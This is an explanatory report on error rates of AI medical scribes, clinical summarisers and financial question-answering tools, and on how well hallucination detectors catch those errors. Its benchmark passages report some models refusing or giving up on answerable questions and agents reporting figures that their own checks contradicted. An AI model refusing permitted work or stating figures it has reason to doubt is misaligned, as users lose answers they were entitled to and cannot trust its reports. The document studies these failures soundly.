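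Some of the remaining errors could harm patients. One scribe recorded half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. Another replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note listed an aspirin allergy, which could lead doctors to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. Other errors are easier to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe at a cardiology clinic that turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care.

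The headline error rate of 31.3% depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues first instructed the reviewer to refute each candidate error wherever possible. When they used a more lenient instruction on a sample of the notes, the share of candidates confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the instruction. One clinician upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and another upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors, so either the 31.3% rate is too low or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a checker shows them.

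Doctors have also rated notes from their own patients' visits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. The doctors found omissions in 18% of 356 draft notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, and remarks from the visit that the AI scribe had wrongly included or misattributed in 9.3%. They graded each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected. In 5.3% of the notes, at least one error scored 4 or 5, such as a wrong dose or a false statement that the patient had diabetes. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about one such draft a day.

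About 32% of the Davis notes had some problem, almost the same share as in the three-product test. The match is probably a coincidence, because the Davis doctors relied on their own judgement of visits they had conducted and spent a median of only 38 seconds filling in the form. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes an outpatient trial in which 47% of staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations. This is a percentage of staff rather than notes, so it isn't comparable to the Davis figure.

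Severity grades also vary between studies. Fox and colleagues rated 77% of their graded findings as critical, far above the shares that Asgari's doctors called major, partly because Fox's method had already discarded most trivial errors. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two models grading the importance of the same details agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.18). A different pair of models, using written criteria, reached a kappa of 0.66. A hospital that wants to compare two scribes should therefore define a serious error before anyone reads a note.

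### Compared with clinicians' own notes

Clinicians make mistakes in their notes too, so an AI scribe's error rate needs to be compared with theirs. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, tested a scribe made by Suki, where several of them worked. Specialists wrote notes from recordings of 97 real visits, and reviewers compared these with the scribe's notes without knowing which was which. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports on a larger comparison by the Veterans Health Administration, with 11 scribes and 18 clinicians. *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* compares a scribe's notes with doctors' handwritten ones at Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa. Asgari's team also had clinicians write notes from transcripts.

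| Comparison | Clinicians' notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Suki, 97 real visits from October 2024 | Hallucinations in 20% of notes | Hallucinations in 31% of notes |
| Asgari's team, mock consultations | Slightly more hallucinations | More omissions |
| Veterans Health Administration, 5 simulated visits | Higher quality scores in all 5 | Lower scores, especially for thoroughness |
| Groote Schuur, 49 hospital encounters | Lower quality scores | Higher quality scores |

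The results for thoroughness conflict. Suki's notes scored 4.22 out of 5 and the specialists' notes scored 3.80, but AI notes were particularly weak on thoroughness in the veterans' study. Sound quality may explain some of this. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the five simulated visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the speakers wore masks. Suki's team excluded very poor recordings. Both studies used versions of the same quality questionnaire. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of emergency notes in which two ratings of the same note had a correlation of only 0.07.

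The specialists in Suki's study had no patient waiting, so their 20% may understate the error rate of notes written in a busy clinic. Handwritten notes, however, are a low standard for comparison. Clinicians' notes also can't safely be treated as correct when checking other notes against them. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts and found material discrepancies in every one, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. This doesn't show that clinicians are worse than the scribes, because the audit used a different standard from the one that produced the 31.3%.

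### Summaries of patient records

A hospital stay can produce hundreds of pages, so a model that summarises the written records has to leave most of the material out and may omit important facts. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies with hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure matches Asgari's rate per sentence, so the range may well mix different units. Only one of the 30 studies analysed the risk to patients.

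A 2024 study, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, compares AI-written and physician-written summaries for handing patients over from the emergency department. On a scale from 1 to 5, the AI summaries scored 4.52 for correctness and 4.06 for patient safety, while the physicians' summaries scored 4.90 and 4.50. The gap in completeness was smaller, at 4.00 against 4.16. Completeness was the physicians' lowest score, which suggests that people also find it hard to decide what a summary needs.

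Prompting matters here as much as it does for consultation notes. *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*, a 2026 study of inpatient rehabilitation reports, found hallucinations in 9.0% of 1,190 phrases. The rate was 1.4% with a section-based prompt, 6.3% with a single prompt and about 19% across the remaining methods combined. Reviewers classed another 19.7% of phrases as deductions. A hospital that also counted these unstated deductions as errors would get an overall rate of 28.7%.

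Hallucinations sometimes outnumber omissions. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a 290-bed Japanese hospital, used Asgari's severity criteria and reported 19 hallucinations and one omission. Ten of the hallucinations were major, including five of the six fabrications. A rehabilitation record may be easier to summarize completely than a conversation, where important facts can come up in any order.

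### Answers to clinical questions

Error rates for clinical questions have been higher, at least per answer. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* found hallucinations in 685 of 1,876 answers (37%) about difficult gastrointestinal cases. The rate ranged from 21.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, both models from 2024. Current models probably do better, since OpenAI reports that error rates have dropped on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

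Dividing the work among several AI agents may also help. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, published in July 2026, tested this on stroke treatment recommendations. The average hallucination rate fell from 33.6% with a single model to 20.6% with the agents, and the omission rate fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. Both rates are still far too high for a stroke team to accept the recommendations without checking them.

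Some researchers test for hallucinations by planting a false detail in the question. For example, they might ask how to treat a patient with raised "serum veltrocin", an invented test. The model should reply that it knows of no such test. Because the test doesn't exist, graders can count any details the model gives about it as hallucinations without debate. The review *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* cites evidence that models gave detailed responses to fabricated clinical inputs in up to 82% of cases.

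In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) used this method in 45 of 100 orthodontic questions. They also graded hallucinations by their likely consequences, since a doctor who acts on an invented treatment protocol may do more harm than one who looks for an invented article.

False details can also reach a model by accident. If a scribe records nifedipine instead of ibuprofen, a doctor who later asks a model about the patient's blood-pressure treatment starts from a false premise. Retrieving the chart would repeat the error. A search of medical references might show that "serum veltrocin" doesn't exist, but not that this patient has never taken nifedipine.

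Many studies of clinical questions don't measure hallucination. Only two of the 11 studies in the Alzheimer's review did. One of the two found no fabricated responses to 60 questions from caregivers, but the true rate could still be nearly 5%.

### Why a groundedness check misses an omission

A groundedness check scores only what a draft contains, so omitting a fact can raise the score. In the 74-year-old's discharge summary, the wrong dose of furosemide lowered the average score to 0.79. If the model had left out furosemide, the other four claims would have averaged 0.96, and the summary would have passed even at a threshold of 0.85, leaving her family doctor with no dose. Software that deletes unsupported sentences can cause the same problem by turning a hallucination into an omission.

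A hospital could use a second model to check whether a note omits anything important. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of an AI judge, half of which had instructions to look for missing information as well as unsupported statements. They gave the judges pairs of notes that differed by one error. The judges ranked the pair correctly 79–94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50–63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. In practice, a judge sees only one note. The version that did best on pairs flagged 8.3% of single notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, so it is almost useless for detecting omissions.

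The researchers think the judges fail for the same reason as a groundedness check. The judges did better when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One method flagged 24.6% of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another, which did everything in a single prompt, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Listing facts first had made matters worse when Asgari's team used it to write notes rather than check them.

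If 18% of notes have an omission, as the Davis doctors found, about 15% of the unflagged notes would have one with the first method and about 13% with the second. Those omissions would remain even if staff corrected every flagged note. The real shares may be higher, because the thresholds didn't carry over to notes from real scribes. But better judges could improve the results. The eight versions ran without step-by-step reasoning, while a model from another developer that did reason flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and under 4% of complete ones.

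Longer notes are another possible remedy. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found that longer notes had fewer omissions but more added errors. The overall error rate fell, but doctors would have more text to read.

### Safeguards built for healthcare

Microsoft's service for building medical chatbots includes checks designed for clinical text. Microsoft's *Built-in Health Safeguards* lists two that are on by default. Evidence verification tests whether the cited evidence exists, is relevant and supports the answer. Clinical code verification looks for invented medical codes, though a genuine code can still be the wrong one for the patient. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* also lists provenance, which shows how the model used its sources. According to Microsoft, a radiology department at Galilee Medical Center used provenance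 to link each statement in a simplified report to the original. These links help a patient or doctor check what the simplified report contains, but they don't show what it leaves out.

Microsoft has offered a check for fabrications and omissions in a private preview that customers must apply to join. Microsoft says another private preview detects clinical conflicts, including a mismatch between the sex in a patient's data and in the note. With access to the patient's record, such a check might have caught an error in the three-product test, in which a patient named John Smith was described as "a 32-year-old woman".

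Published accuracy figures for these safeguards are hard to find. Microsoft warns that they "aren't foolproof" and makes customers responsible for measuring ungrounded answers. It has tested the service only in English and advises against entering identifiable patient information. The closest figures are for a separate Microsoft product, a set of healthcare agents, which Microsoft evaluates with TBFact. This automatic measure of included, distorted and omitted facts agreed with human experts at a kappa of 0.76. By this measure, an agent that compiles patients' histories included up to 94% of the most important facts. Even at 94%, a history with 20 such facts would lack about one on average.

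Tortus offers monitoring instead of a check on each answer. According to marketing material accompanying the paper by Asgari and colleagues, every Tortus deployment now includes the company's system for tracking documentation errors. The material advertises "real-time safety assurance", but monitoring can reveal a rising error rate without stopping any particular wrong note.

A hospital could test an omission check by deleting one known fact from each of several hundred old notes. Deleting a fact is harder than changing a digit because notes repeat facts. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of their attempts failed, mostly because the fact remained in some form or the note no longer read naturally. Notes that still mention the fact elsewhere are worth keeping as a separate test, since even the improved methods failed when the missing statement still appeared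 under another heading.

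## How often financial AI tools still get figures and filings wrong

Many financial answers are numbers that no document contains, whereas a discharge summary should contain only facts from the patient's chart. If a bank's credit analyst asks how easily a borrower can pay its interest, the model has to find two figures in the borrower's accounts and divide one by the other. A groundedness check can compare those two figures with the accounts, but it can't look up the result there.

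Finding the right figures is also difficult. A number in a financial table is hard to interpret without its row label, its column heading and any note such as "in thousands", and software that splits the document into passages may separate the number from these. Companies also name their financial years differently. Many Japanese companies call the year that ended in March 2025 "fiscal 2024", while most American companies would call it fiscal 2025. A company may also restate a figure, which means publishing a corrected version in a later report. The earlier report still contains the old number, so a model can quote that report accurately and still give the wrong figure.

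Some questions have two correct answers. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's 2023 operating income, which was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its "Family of Apps" segment.

### Correct figures, wrong ratio

Suppose the engineering company has a bank loan that requires its operating profit to be at least 2.5 times its interest expense. Its accounts, which are invented, contain these figures:

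| £ million | Six months to 30 June 2026 | Year to 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | 48 | 90 |
| Interest expense | 16 | 32 |

The analyst asks for the company's interest cover in the first half of 2026. The model replies, "Operating profit was £48 million and interest expense was £32 million, so interest cover was 1.5." Both figures are in the accounts and the division is right, but the model has divided six months' profit by a full year's interest:

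$$\frac{48}{32}=1.5\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\frac{48}{16}=3.0$$

The company easily meets the loan's terms, but the answer suggests that it has broken them. A calculator wouldn't help, because the arithmetic is correct. A groundedness check might pass both inputs unless it also compared their dates. A stricter check that penalised any number missing from the source would also penalise the correct answer, 3.0, which isn't in the accounts. Making the model list the period, unit and page of each input would help more, because the analyst could then see that the columns don't match.

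Current models still make this kind of mistake. *DeepFinance* (Hahn et al., 2026) tested 22 model set-ups on 21 private equity and investment banking tasks that take a professional 27 hours on average. The best, GPT-6 Astra, met 57.6% of the criteria that experts had written. The models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, or found important evidence and didn't act on it. *FinFIRST* (2026), a test of search agents, found that every model scored 5 to 22 percentage points lower on computing and stating the answer than on finding the raw data. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the test's strictest measure, fully meeting the criteria on 88 of 123 questions.

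### FinanceBench, then and now

The best-known test of this kind dates from 2023. Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, in *FINANCEBENCH*, collected 10,231 questions about 40 companies listed in the United States, with answers from 361 of their public filings. About two-thirds of the questions they classified need a calculation or a comparison of numbers. The researchers then graded 16 set-ups by hand on a sample of 150 questions. These are five of the results:

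| Model and what it could read | Correct | False | No answer | False, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, searching all filings together | 29 | 20 | 101 | 41% |
| Llama 2, searching all filings together | 29 | 104 | 17 | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, searching only the right filing | 75 | 17 | 58 | 18% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with the filing in the prompt | 118 | 26 | 6 | 18% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with the right pages in the prompt | 128 | 22 | 0 | 15% |

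The paper's main finding is that GPT-4-Turbo with retrieval answered incorrectly or refused to answer 81% of the questions. This is not a hallucination rate, because only 13% of the responses were false and the other 68% were refusals. Llama 2 answered as many questions correctly but gave five times as many false answers. The two models would get the same accuracy score, although a bank would much prefer GPT-4-Turbo's refusals to Llama 2's false answers.

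The third and fourth rows show a harder choice. Putting the filing in the prompt gave 43 more correct answers than searching it, but also nine more false ones. Under a scoring rule that takes off L points for each false answer, the fuller prompt is better only when

$$118-26L>75-17L,\quad\text{or}\quad L<4.8$$

If a bank thinks one false answer does as much harm as five correct answers do good, it should choose the system that answers fewer questions.

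Retrieval has improved much since then. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that lets the model search repeatedly, look for terms inside a filing and open long stretches of it. With GPT-5-mini, the system answered 92% of the 150 questions correctly, compared with 24% for traditional retrieval. The same model got 94% when the researchers gave it the right page, so few of the remaining errors come from the search. The system is more expensive than a single search because it processes nearly eight times as much text per question.

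The 92% figure doesn't distinguish false answers from refusals. It may also slightly overstate the models' ability, because the 150 questions have been public since 2023 and could be in their training data. But Islam and colleagues acknowledge that some of their official answers are open to dispute, so even a perfect system might not score 100%.

Older tests that supply the relevant table also now barely distinguish between models. *FINESSE-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83% on FinQA, 91% on ConvFinQA and 96% on TAT-QA, which all test calculations from company reports. Those scores are only two to four points higher than those of the much older Sonnet 3.7.

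### Misspelled questions and missing documents

In *Expect the Unexpected*, Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) built FailSafeQA to test how language models handle mistakes that bank staff make, such as typing errors, missing words and forgotten attachments. They used 220 cases based on American companies' annual reports and altered either the question or the document. Another language model graded each response from 1 to 6, with 4 or above counting as acceptable. When the document was missing or irrelevant, the acceptable response was to decline to answer.

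| Model | Original question | Misspelled | Incomplete | No document | Wrong document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 98% | 96% | 96% | 51% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94% | 94% | 43% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95% | 94% | 93% | 68% | 89% |
| Palmyra-Fin | 96% | 93% | 92% | 66% | 95% |

Bad spelling hardly mattered, but when no document reached o3-mini, it gave an unacceptable response about half the time. Averaged over missing and wrong documents, it responded acceptably to 63% of questions but only 27% of requests to write something, such as a blog post. A bank could prevent many of these errors by having ordinary software check that the upload worked before running the model, though software can't as easily detect that someone has uploaded the wrong company's report.

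To combine the two abilities in one score, the researchers used a formula like F1:

$$\frac{1.25\,RG}{0.25\,G+R}$$

R is the share of cases in which the model handled the original question and all the altered but answerable versions, and G is the share of unanswerable cases in which it properly declined to answer. Palmyra-Fin, a product of Writer, the company that ran the test, scored highest at 0.81. The formula gives more weight to G than to R. With equal weights, Qwen2.5-32B would have scored about as high.

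Which model suits a bank depends on how often documents are missing or wrong. Suppose staff ask 1,000 clearly worded questions, and the document is missing or wrong for 5% of them, with the two problems equally common. At the rates in the table, o3-mini would give about 40 unacceptable responses and Palmyra-Fin about 48. At 20%, o3-mini would give about 98 and Palmyra-Fin about 71.

These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about today's best models. The trade-off between missing answers and wrong ones remains, though. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked newer models for 500 single figures, such as a company's revenue in one quarter. With extended reasoning and only web search, Claude Opus 4.5 got 19.8% right and Gemini 3 Pro 69.2%, although Claude had a weaker search tool that returned only snippets of pages. Claude often found relevant information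 but didn't commit to an answer. Its "gave up" rate was 55%, compared with under 1% for Gemini. Most of Gemini's failures were therefore probably wrong figures, which are harder to notice than missing answers.

With access to a structured financial database, both models answered about 91% of questions correctly. Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, which supplied both the database and the official answers. A bank with less tidy data should expect lower accuracy.

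*K-FinHallu* (2026), a Korean test of financial conversations, counts justified and unjustified refusals separately.

### A junior analyst's work

Vals AI, the company behind the legal research comparison, also tests agents on questions that a junior investment banker might get. People with experience at banks, hedge funds and startups wrote the original 537 questions, according to *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025). The second version has 927 questions, 450 of them in a private test set, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*. In one question, the agent must compare how efficiently Home Depot and Lowe's manage their inventory.

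Three language models grade each answer against a checklist. An answer that fails any "dealbreaker" item scores zero. Otherwise, it gets partial credit. In June 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.86%, and the strongest models answered only about 46% of the questions perfectly. The best scores were above 70% for analysing earnings and for general questions about filings. They were no higher than 23% for financial modelling and for comparing past takeovers, because those tasks require many calculations that build on each other.

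Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first on 19 November, with 69.47% on version 2.1. The top 20 models were within seven points, and one of them, Muse Ember, cost 6 cents per question, against $4.83 for the leader. Some of the rise in the best score since June may come from changes to the test. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* lists a best score of 64.37% in May on the easier version 1.1, which was higher than the best on version 2 a month later.

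As in Vals AI's legal test, an agent can lose marks without giving a false answer. It gets zero if it takes longer than two hours, and the official answer may sometimes be wrong. In a published sample, Vals AI asked whether Centene, an American health insurer, had to pay its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025. The model replied that Centene as a whole owed nothing but that some of its local plans owed rebates, and it cited $87.5 million in rebates paid in Missouri. It lost marks because the checklist required a plain "no" for both years. The model's answer was arguably better than the official one, since these rebates depend on individual plans.

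AI models also make mistakes on long loan contracts. On Vals AI's *CorpFin* test, which asks questions about credit agreements, the best score in August was 73.19%, by Claude Opus 5. Vals AI has retired the test because scores had levelled off.

Specialised products may do better than general models, but the evidence is limited. *FORCE-Bench* (2026) reports accuracy of 0.77 for an agent built for corporate finance work, compared with 0.67 for GPT-5.5 and 0.56 for Claude Opus 4.7. The general models ran at low reasoning effort, which probably lowered their scores, and the margins of error for the top two scores overlap.

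### Wrong digits, wrong periods and invented causes

AI tools can misread figures in scanned documents, an error that digital filings mostly avoid. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) asks agents to find one figure in scanned US Treasury records, and a script checks the reply. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 64.8% of attempts and Gemini 4 Argon in 60.0%. Most failures were wrong numbers, often off by a single digit. The agents also tended to report the figure they had read even when their own check contradicted it. Opus answered quickly but misread more. Argon often ran out of time but was usually right when it answered, so a bank might reasonably prefer it despite its lower score.

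Reporting periods cause errors even when the data is clean. In Kim and Huang's test, Claude did 5.6 points worse on companies outside the United States, a gap Kim and Huang attribute to mismatched fiscal years. Among companies whose fiscal year ends in December, Claude did slightly better on the foreign ones.

The models that Wang and colleagues tested were surprisingly bad at using a user's answers to work out which figure the user wanted. The researchers gave agents 173 ambiguous questions and a simulated user who could answer yes-or-no questions. GPT-5 got 20.2% right, and the best model on the full set got 28.9%. When the researchers supplied the intended meaning, all five models they tested this way got at least 90%. When they forced GPT-5 to ask four questions, its accuracy fell to 1.5%.

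These scores are low partly because the researchers dropped questions that a model could often answer correctly without clarification. Their choice of default reading is also debatable. For Meta's operating income, they treat the segment's figure as the default, though many analysts would assume the question meant the whole company. But the test does expose a weakness in ordinary scoring. With search and no chance to ask for clarification, GPT-4o scored 37.0% if the default reading counted as correct and 12.1% if the intended one did. Wang and colleagues list restated figures as another source of ambiguity, but none of their 173 questions covers them.

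Models seem to invent information less often when they analyse figures they already have. In *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), models explored data from annual reports and wrote down their findings. Unsupported information appeared in 4.98% of findings from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 2.56% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.93% from GPT-5 Mini. A typical error was to explain a change in the figures by an event, such as an acquisition, that wasn't in the data. The explanation could be true, which makes the error harder to catch. These rates are per finding, so a report with several findings would be more likely to contain an error.

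### What live use would have to show

All of these figures come from tests, so they don't measure the error rate of tools that a bank's customers or staff use. The investment firm Bridgewater tested models on sorting news articles, a task from its own kind of work. Its paper *learning to replicate expert judgment in financial tasks* reports that better instructions and labels raised accuracy from about 50% to the mid-70s. Even with the firm's best prompts, the leading models it tried stayed below 80%, the level its investors would want before trusting such a system in their daily work. Because sorting news is a matter of judgement, the result doesn't show how often a model misquotes a filing.

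The supervisory guidance for banks and brokers sets no error rate, and FINRA's finding that a quarter of its member firms use generative AI doesn't measure accuracy. A bank could measure its own error rate by randomly sampling a few hundred answers its tool gave and having an analyst trace every figure to its table, unit and period. It would also need to sample the questions the tool refused, to find out how many the tool could have answered from the bank's documents.

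## How many remaining errors automatic detectors catch

An automatic detector checks each answer before delivery. A bank that samples its tool's past answers also learns how often the tool is wrong, but only after customers have read the wrong answers. Platforms sell detectors called groundedness checks, and researchers have tested many other kinds.

### Four ways to detect a hallucination

Suppose again that a discharge summary lists 80 mg of furosemide when the chart says 40 mg. One way to catch the error is with a comparison model, a small classifier that developers train on pairs of texts that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. Such models are fast and cheap to run, but some can read only short texts. *ORION Grounded in Context* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the vendor Deepchecks that takes only 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 words, so the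 software first has to search the source for relevant passages. The model had an F1 of 0.83 on RAGTruth, a public collection of model-written answers in which people marked the hallucinations.

A judge is a general language model instructed to look for statements in a summary that the chart doesn't support. It checks either the whole summary at once or each claim separately.

Other detectors ignore the chart and ask the model the same question several times. If three of five answers say 40 mg and two say 80 mg, at least one dose is wrong. Semantic entropy measures this disagreement. In its simplest form, it groups the answers by meaning and calculates

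$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

where p_i is the share of answers with meaning i. The three-to-two split gives 0.67, and five identical answers give 0. But H is also 0 if the model misreads the chart in the same way five times, so a consistent error gets through. These methods also need 5 to 20 answers per question, according to *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), which multiplies the cost.

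Exact matching uses no language model at all. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, explain how the software company FlowX scores a figure that a model has copied from a document:

| Test | Weight | Correct total, €1,234.56 | Two digits swapped, €1,243.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figure appears in the source | 0.30 | Pass | Fail |
| It appears beside the right label, such as "Total Due" | 0.40 | Pass | Fail |
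| It has the format of a sum of money | 0.15 | Pass | Pass |
| It is in a plausible range | 0.15 | Pass | Pass |
| Score | | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The label matters most because a chart that lists 80 mg of another drug still contains "80 mg". FlowX's method also gives credit for near matches, to allow for formatting differences. That is risky with numbers. The two totals in the table, for example, differ only in the order of two digits.

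### Results on documents and legal answers

In FaithBench, a 2024 test, the best detectors then available were right only about half the time. The test deliberately uses 75 articles on which existing detectors often disagreed, with ten model-written summaries of each.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested more detectors on FaithBench, excluding summaries that human annotators had found ambiguous or harmless. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad summaries flagged and the share of sound ones passed, so guessing scores 50%. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, at 68.8%, and scored 79.8% on RAGTruth's summaries with the same prompt. FaithBench's hard cases explain part of that gap, and RAGTruth's answers come from older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, whose mistakes may be easier to spot.

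The researchers then showed the judge nine other summaries of the same article in which people had marked the hallucinations. Balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%. The judge caught 322 of 396 bad summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 good ones (13%). This method is useful to a company that ranks models on a fixed set of articles, as Vectara does, but a hospital won't have nine marked summaries of a new patient's chart.

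The most relevant test for law comes from Thomson Reuters, in *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (Trautmann, Ostapuk et al., 2024). GPT-4o slightly altered answers that legal professionals had verified. In one sound answer, the duty to preserve documents ends when the litigation is resolved or the party no longer reasonably anticipates it. In the altered version, the duty ends when the party files a motion to dismiss. These results are for the 316 answers in the test set. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for sound and altered answers, so guessing scores about 0.5.

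| Detector | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Similarity of wording, using a legal language model | 0.493 |
| Vectara's comparison model, newer version | 0.562 |
| Comparison model trained on the company's own data | 0.615 |
| Agreement across repeated answers | 0.661 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.755 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, claim by claim | 0.774 |

The first row confirms that checking for similar wording does not catch small changes. The paper's headline score of 0.80 comes from the smaller set used to tune the methods, so 0.774 is the fairer figure. The claim-by-claim judge took 26.1 seconds per answer, compared with 2.2 for GPT-4o, but sorted only about four more of the 316 answers correctly. In the tuning set, the claim-by-claim judge missed 12 of 59 factual inaccuracies. All of these models are now old, and GPT-4o's deliberate changes may differ from the errors a research tool makes on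 its own.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, focusing on signals from the model that wrote the answer, such as its stated confidence, its agreement with itself and its internal activity. Asking a model how sure it is works badly. With the smallest of the four models, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.58, while three measures of agreement had 0.68 to 0.69. Agreement didn't always do better, though, and no family of detectors was best everywhere.

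*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* cites a published AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, but Li and colleagues measured only 0.51 to 0.61 on RAGTruth's questions, depending on the model. On summaries, none of the 16 detectors exceeded 0.70 with any of the four models. The models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and some of the hallucination labels are probably wrong because GPT-4o-mini assigned them.

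Judges do better when the source is available. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026), from a laboratory of the Russian bank Sber, tested several detectors on RAGTruth's three tasks. In this table, a probe is a classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input.

| Detector, AUROC | Answers to questions | Summaries | Descriptions of data records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model (ModernBERT) | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
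| Comparison model (DeBERTa) | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Probe | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Small judge (Qwen3-4B), no extra training | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as a judge, no extra training | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Small judge, trained on labelled examples | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Training made a small model better than a much more capable commercial one, but the training examples resembled the test. A hospital would need thousands of its own labelled summaries to be confident of the same gain. Judges also do well when they have a complete and compact list of the facts. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested models on his own biography, and the best judges reached an F1 of 0.93 at finding known errors about him. A patient's chart is much longer and less tidy, so judges may do less well with one.

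### The cloud providers' own checks

Shelf, which sells knowledge-management software, tested Azure's groundedness check on 1,000 answers, 250 of which it had swapped with one another. In Shelf's *Exposing the Limitations of Azure Groundedness Service in Detecting Hallucinations*, the check caught 88 of the swapped answers (35%) and wrongly flagged 33 of the other 750 (4%). The answers were short and the swaps random, so the result is weak evidence of how well the check would catch one wrong figure in a long summary. Shelf also compared its result with other detectors' scores on RAGTruth, a different dataset.

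Azure's recall was much higher in a larger test, *HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025), which ran seven detectors on about 6,500 examples, half of them hallucinated. Azure's check caught 80% of the hallucinations with 78% precision, and Google's caught 92% with 67% precision. These figures imply that Azure wrongly flagged about 22% of the texts without hallucinations and Google about 45%.

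The Azure and Google detectors both did much worse on some material that resembles professional work. On questions about medical research, Azure was right 60% of the time and Google 54%. In another set of questions, researchers had replaced correct answers with a different number, date or phrase from the same passage, creating errors similar to a wrong dose in a discharge summary. Azure got 71% of these right, Google 59%, and an open model from the company Patronus 88%.

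Emery and colleagues work for Quotient AI, whose detector ranked first overall. They created many of the hallucinations by pairing a summary with an unrelated document, a mismatch that is easier to catch than a subtle error. They also added irrelevant passages only to the examples without hallucinations, which may have raised the number of false positives. Azure's check failed to run on 304 of the longest texts, so its score may be too high.

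Errors that models make by themselves seem harder to find. In Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison*, seven models each answered 69 questions that health professionals had sent to drug information centres, and people marked the hallucinations in the 483 answers. Six rival detectors, including those from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, correctly judged whether an answer contained a hallucination in 54–62% of cases, and Amazon's did best. A detector that passed every answer would have scored about 55%, because about 45% of the answers contained a hallucination. Microsoft's and Google's detectors had F1 scores of only 22–24% at finding the particular claims that were wrong.

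Blue Guardrails sells a competing product, which it says scored 94.4% on the same test, so this comparison also has a conflict of interest. Azure's check could process only 294 of the answers because the source texts for the rest were too long. Still, the human labels and real questions make this test more relevant to a hospital than Shelf's test, which used swapped answers.

### From detection rate to delivered errors

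Suppose a bank's chatbot drafts 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. A detector with 80% recall stops 80 and misses 20. If it also wrongly blocks 10% of the 900 correct answers, it withholds 90 of them, or 9% of all drafts, and delivers 810. Customers receive 830 answers, of which 20, or 2.4%, are wrong.

If b is the share of drafts that are wrong, r the detector's recall and f the share of sound answers it blocks, the general formula is

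$$\text{residual error rate}=\frac{b(1-r)}{b(1-r)+(1-b)(1-f)}$$

Applying the measured rates to the same 1,000 drafts gives a rough estimate of how each detector would perform for the bank, though the rates would differ on the bank's own documents.

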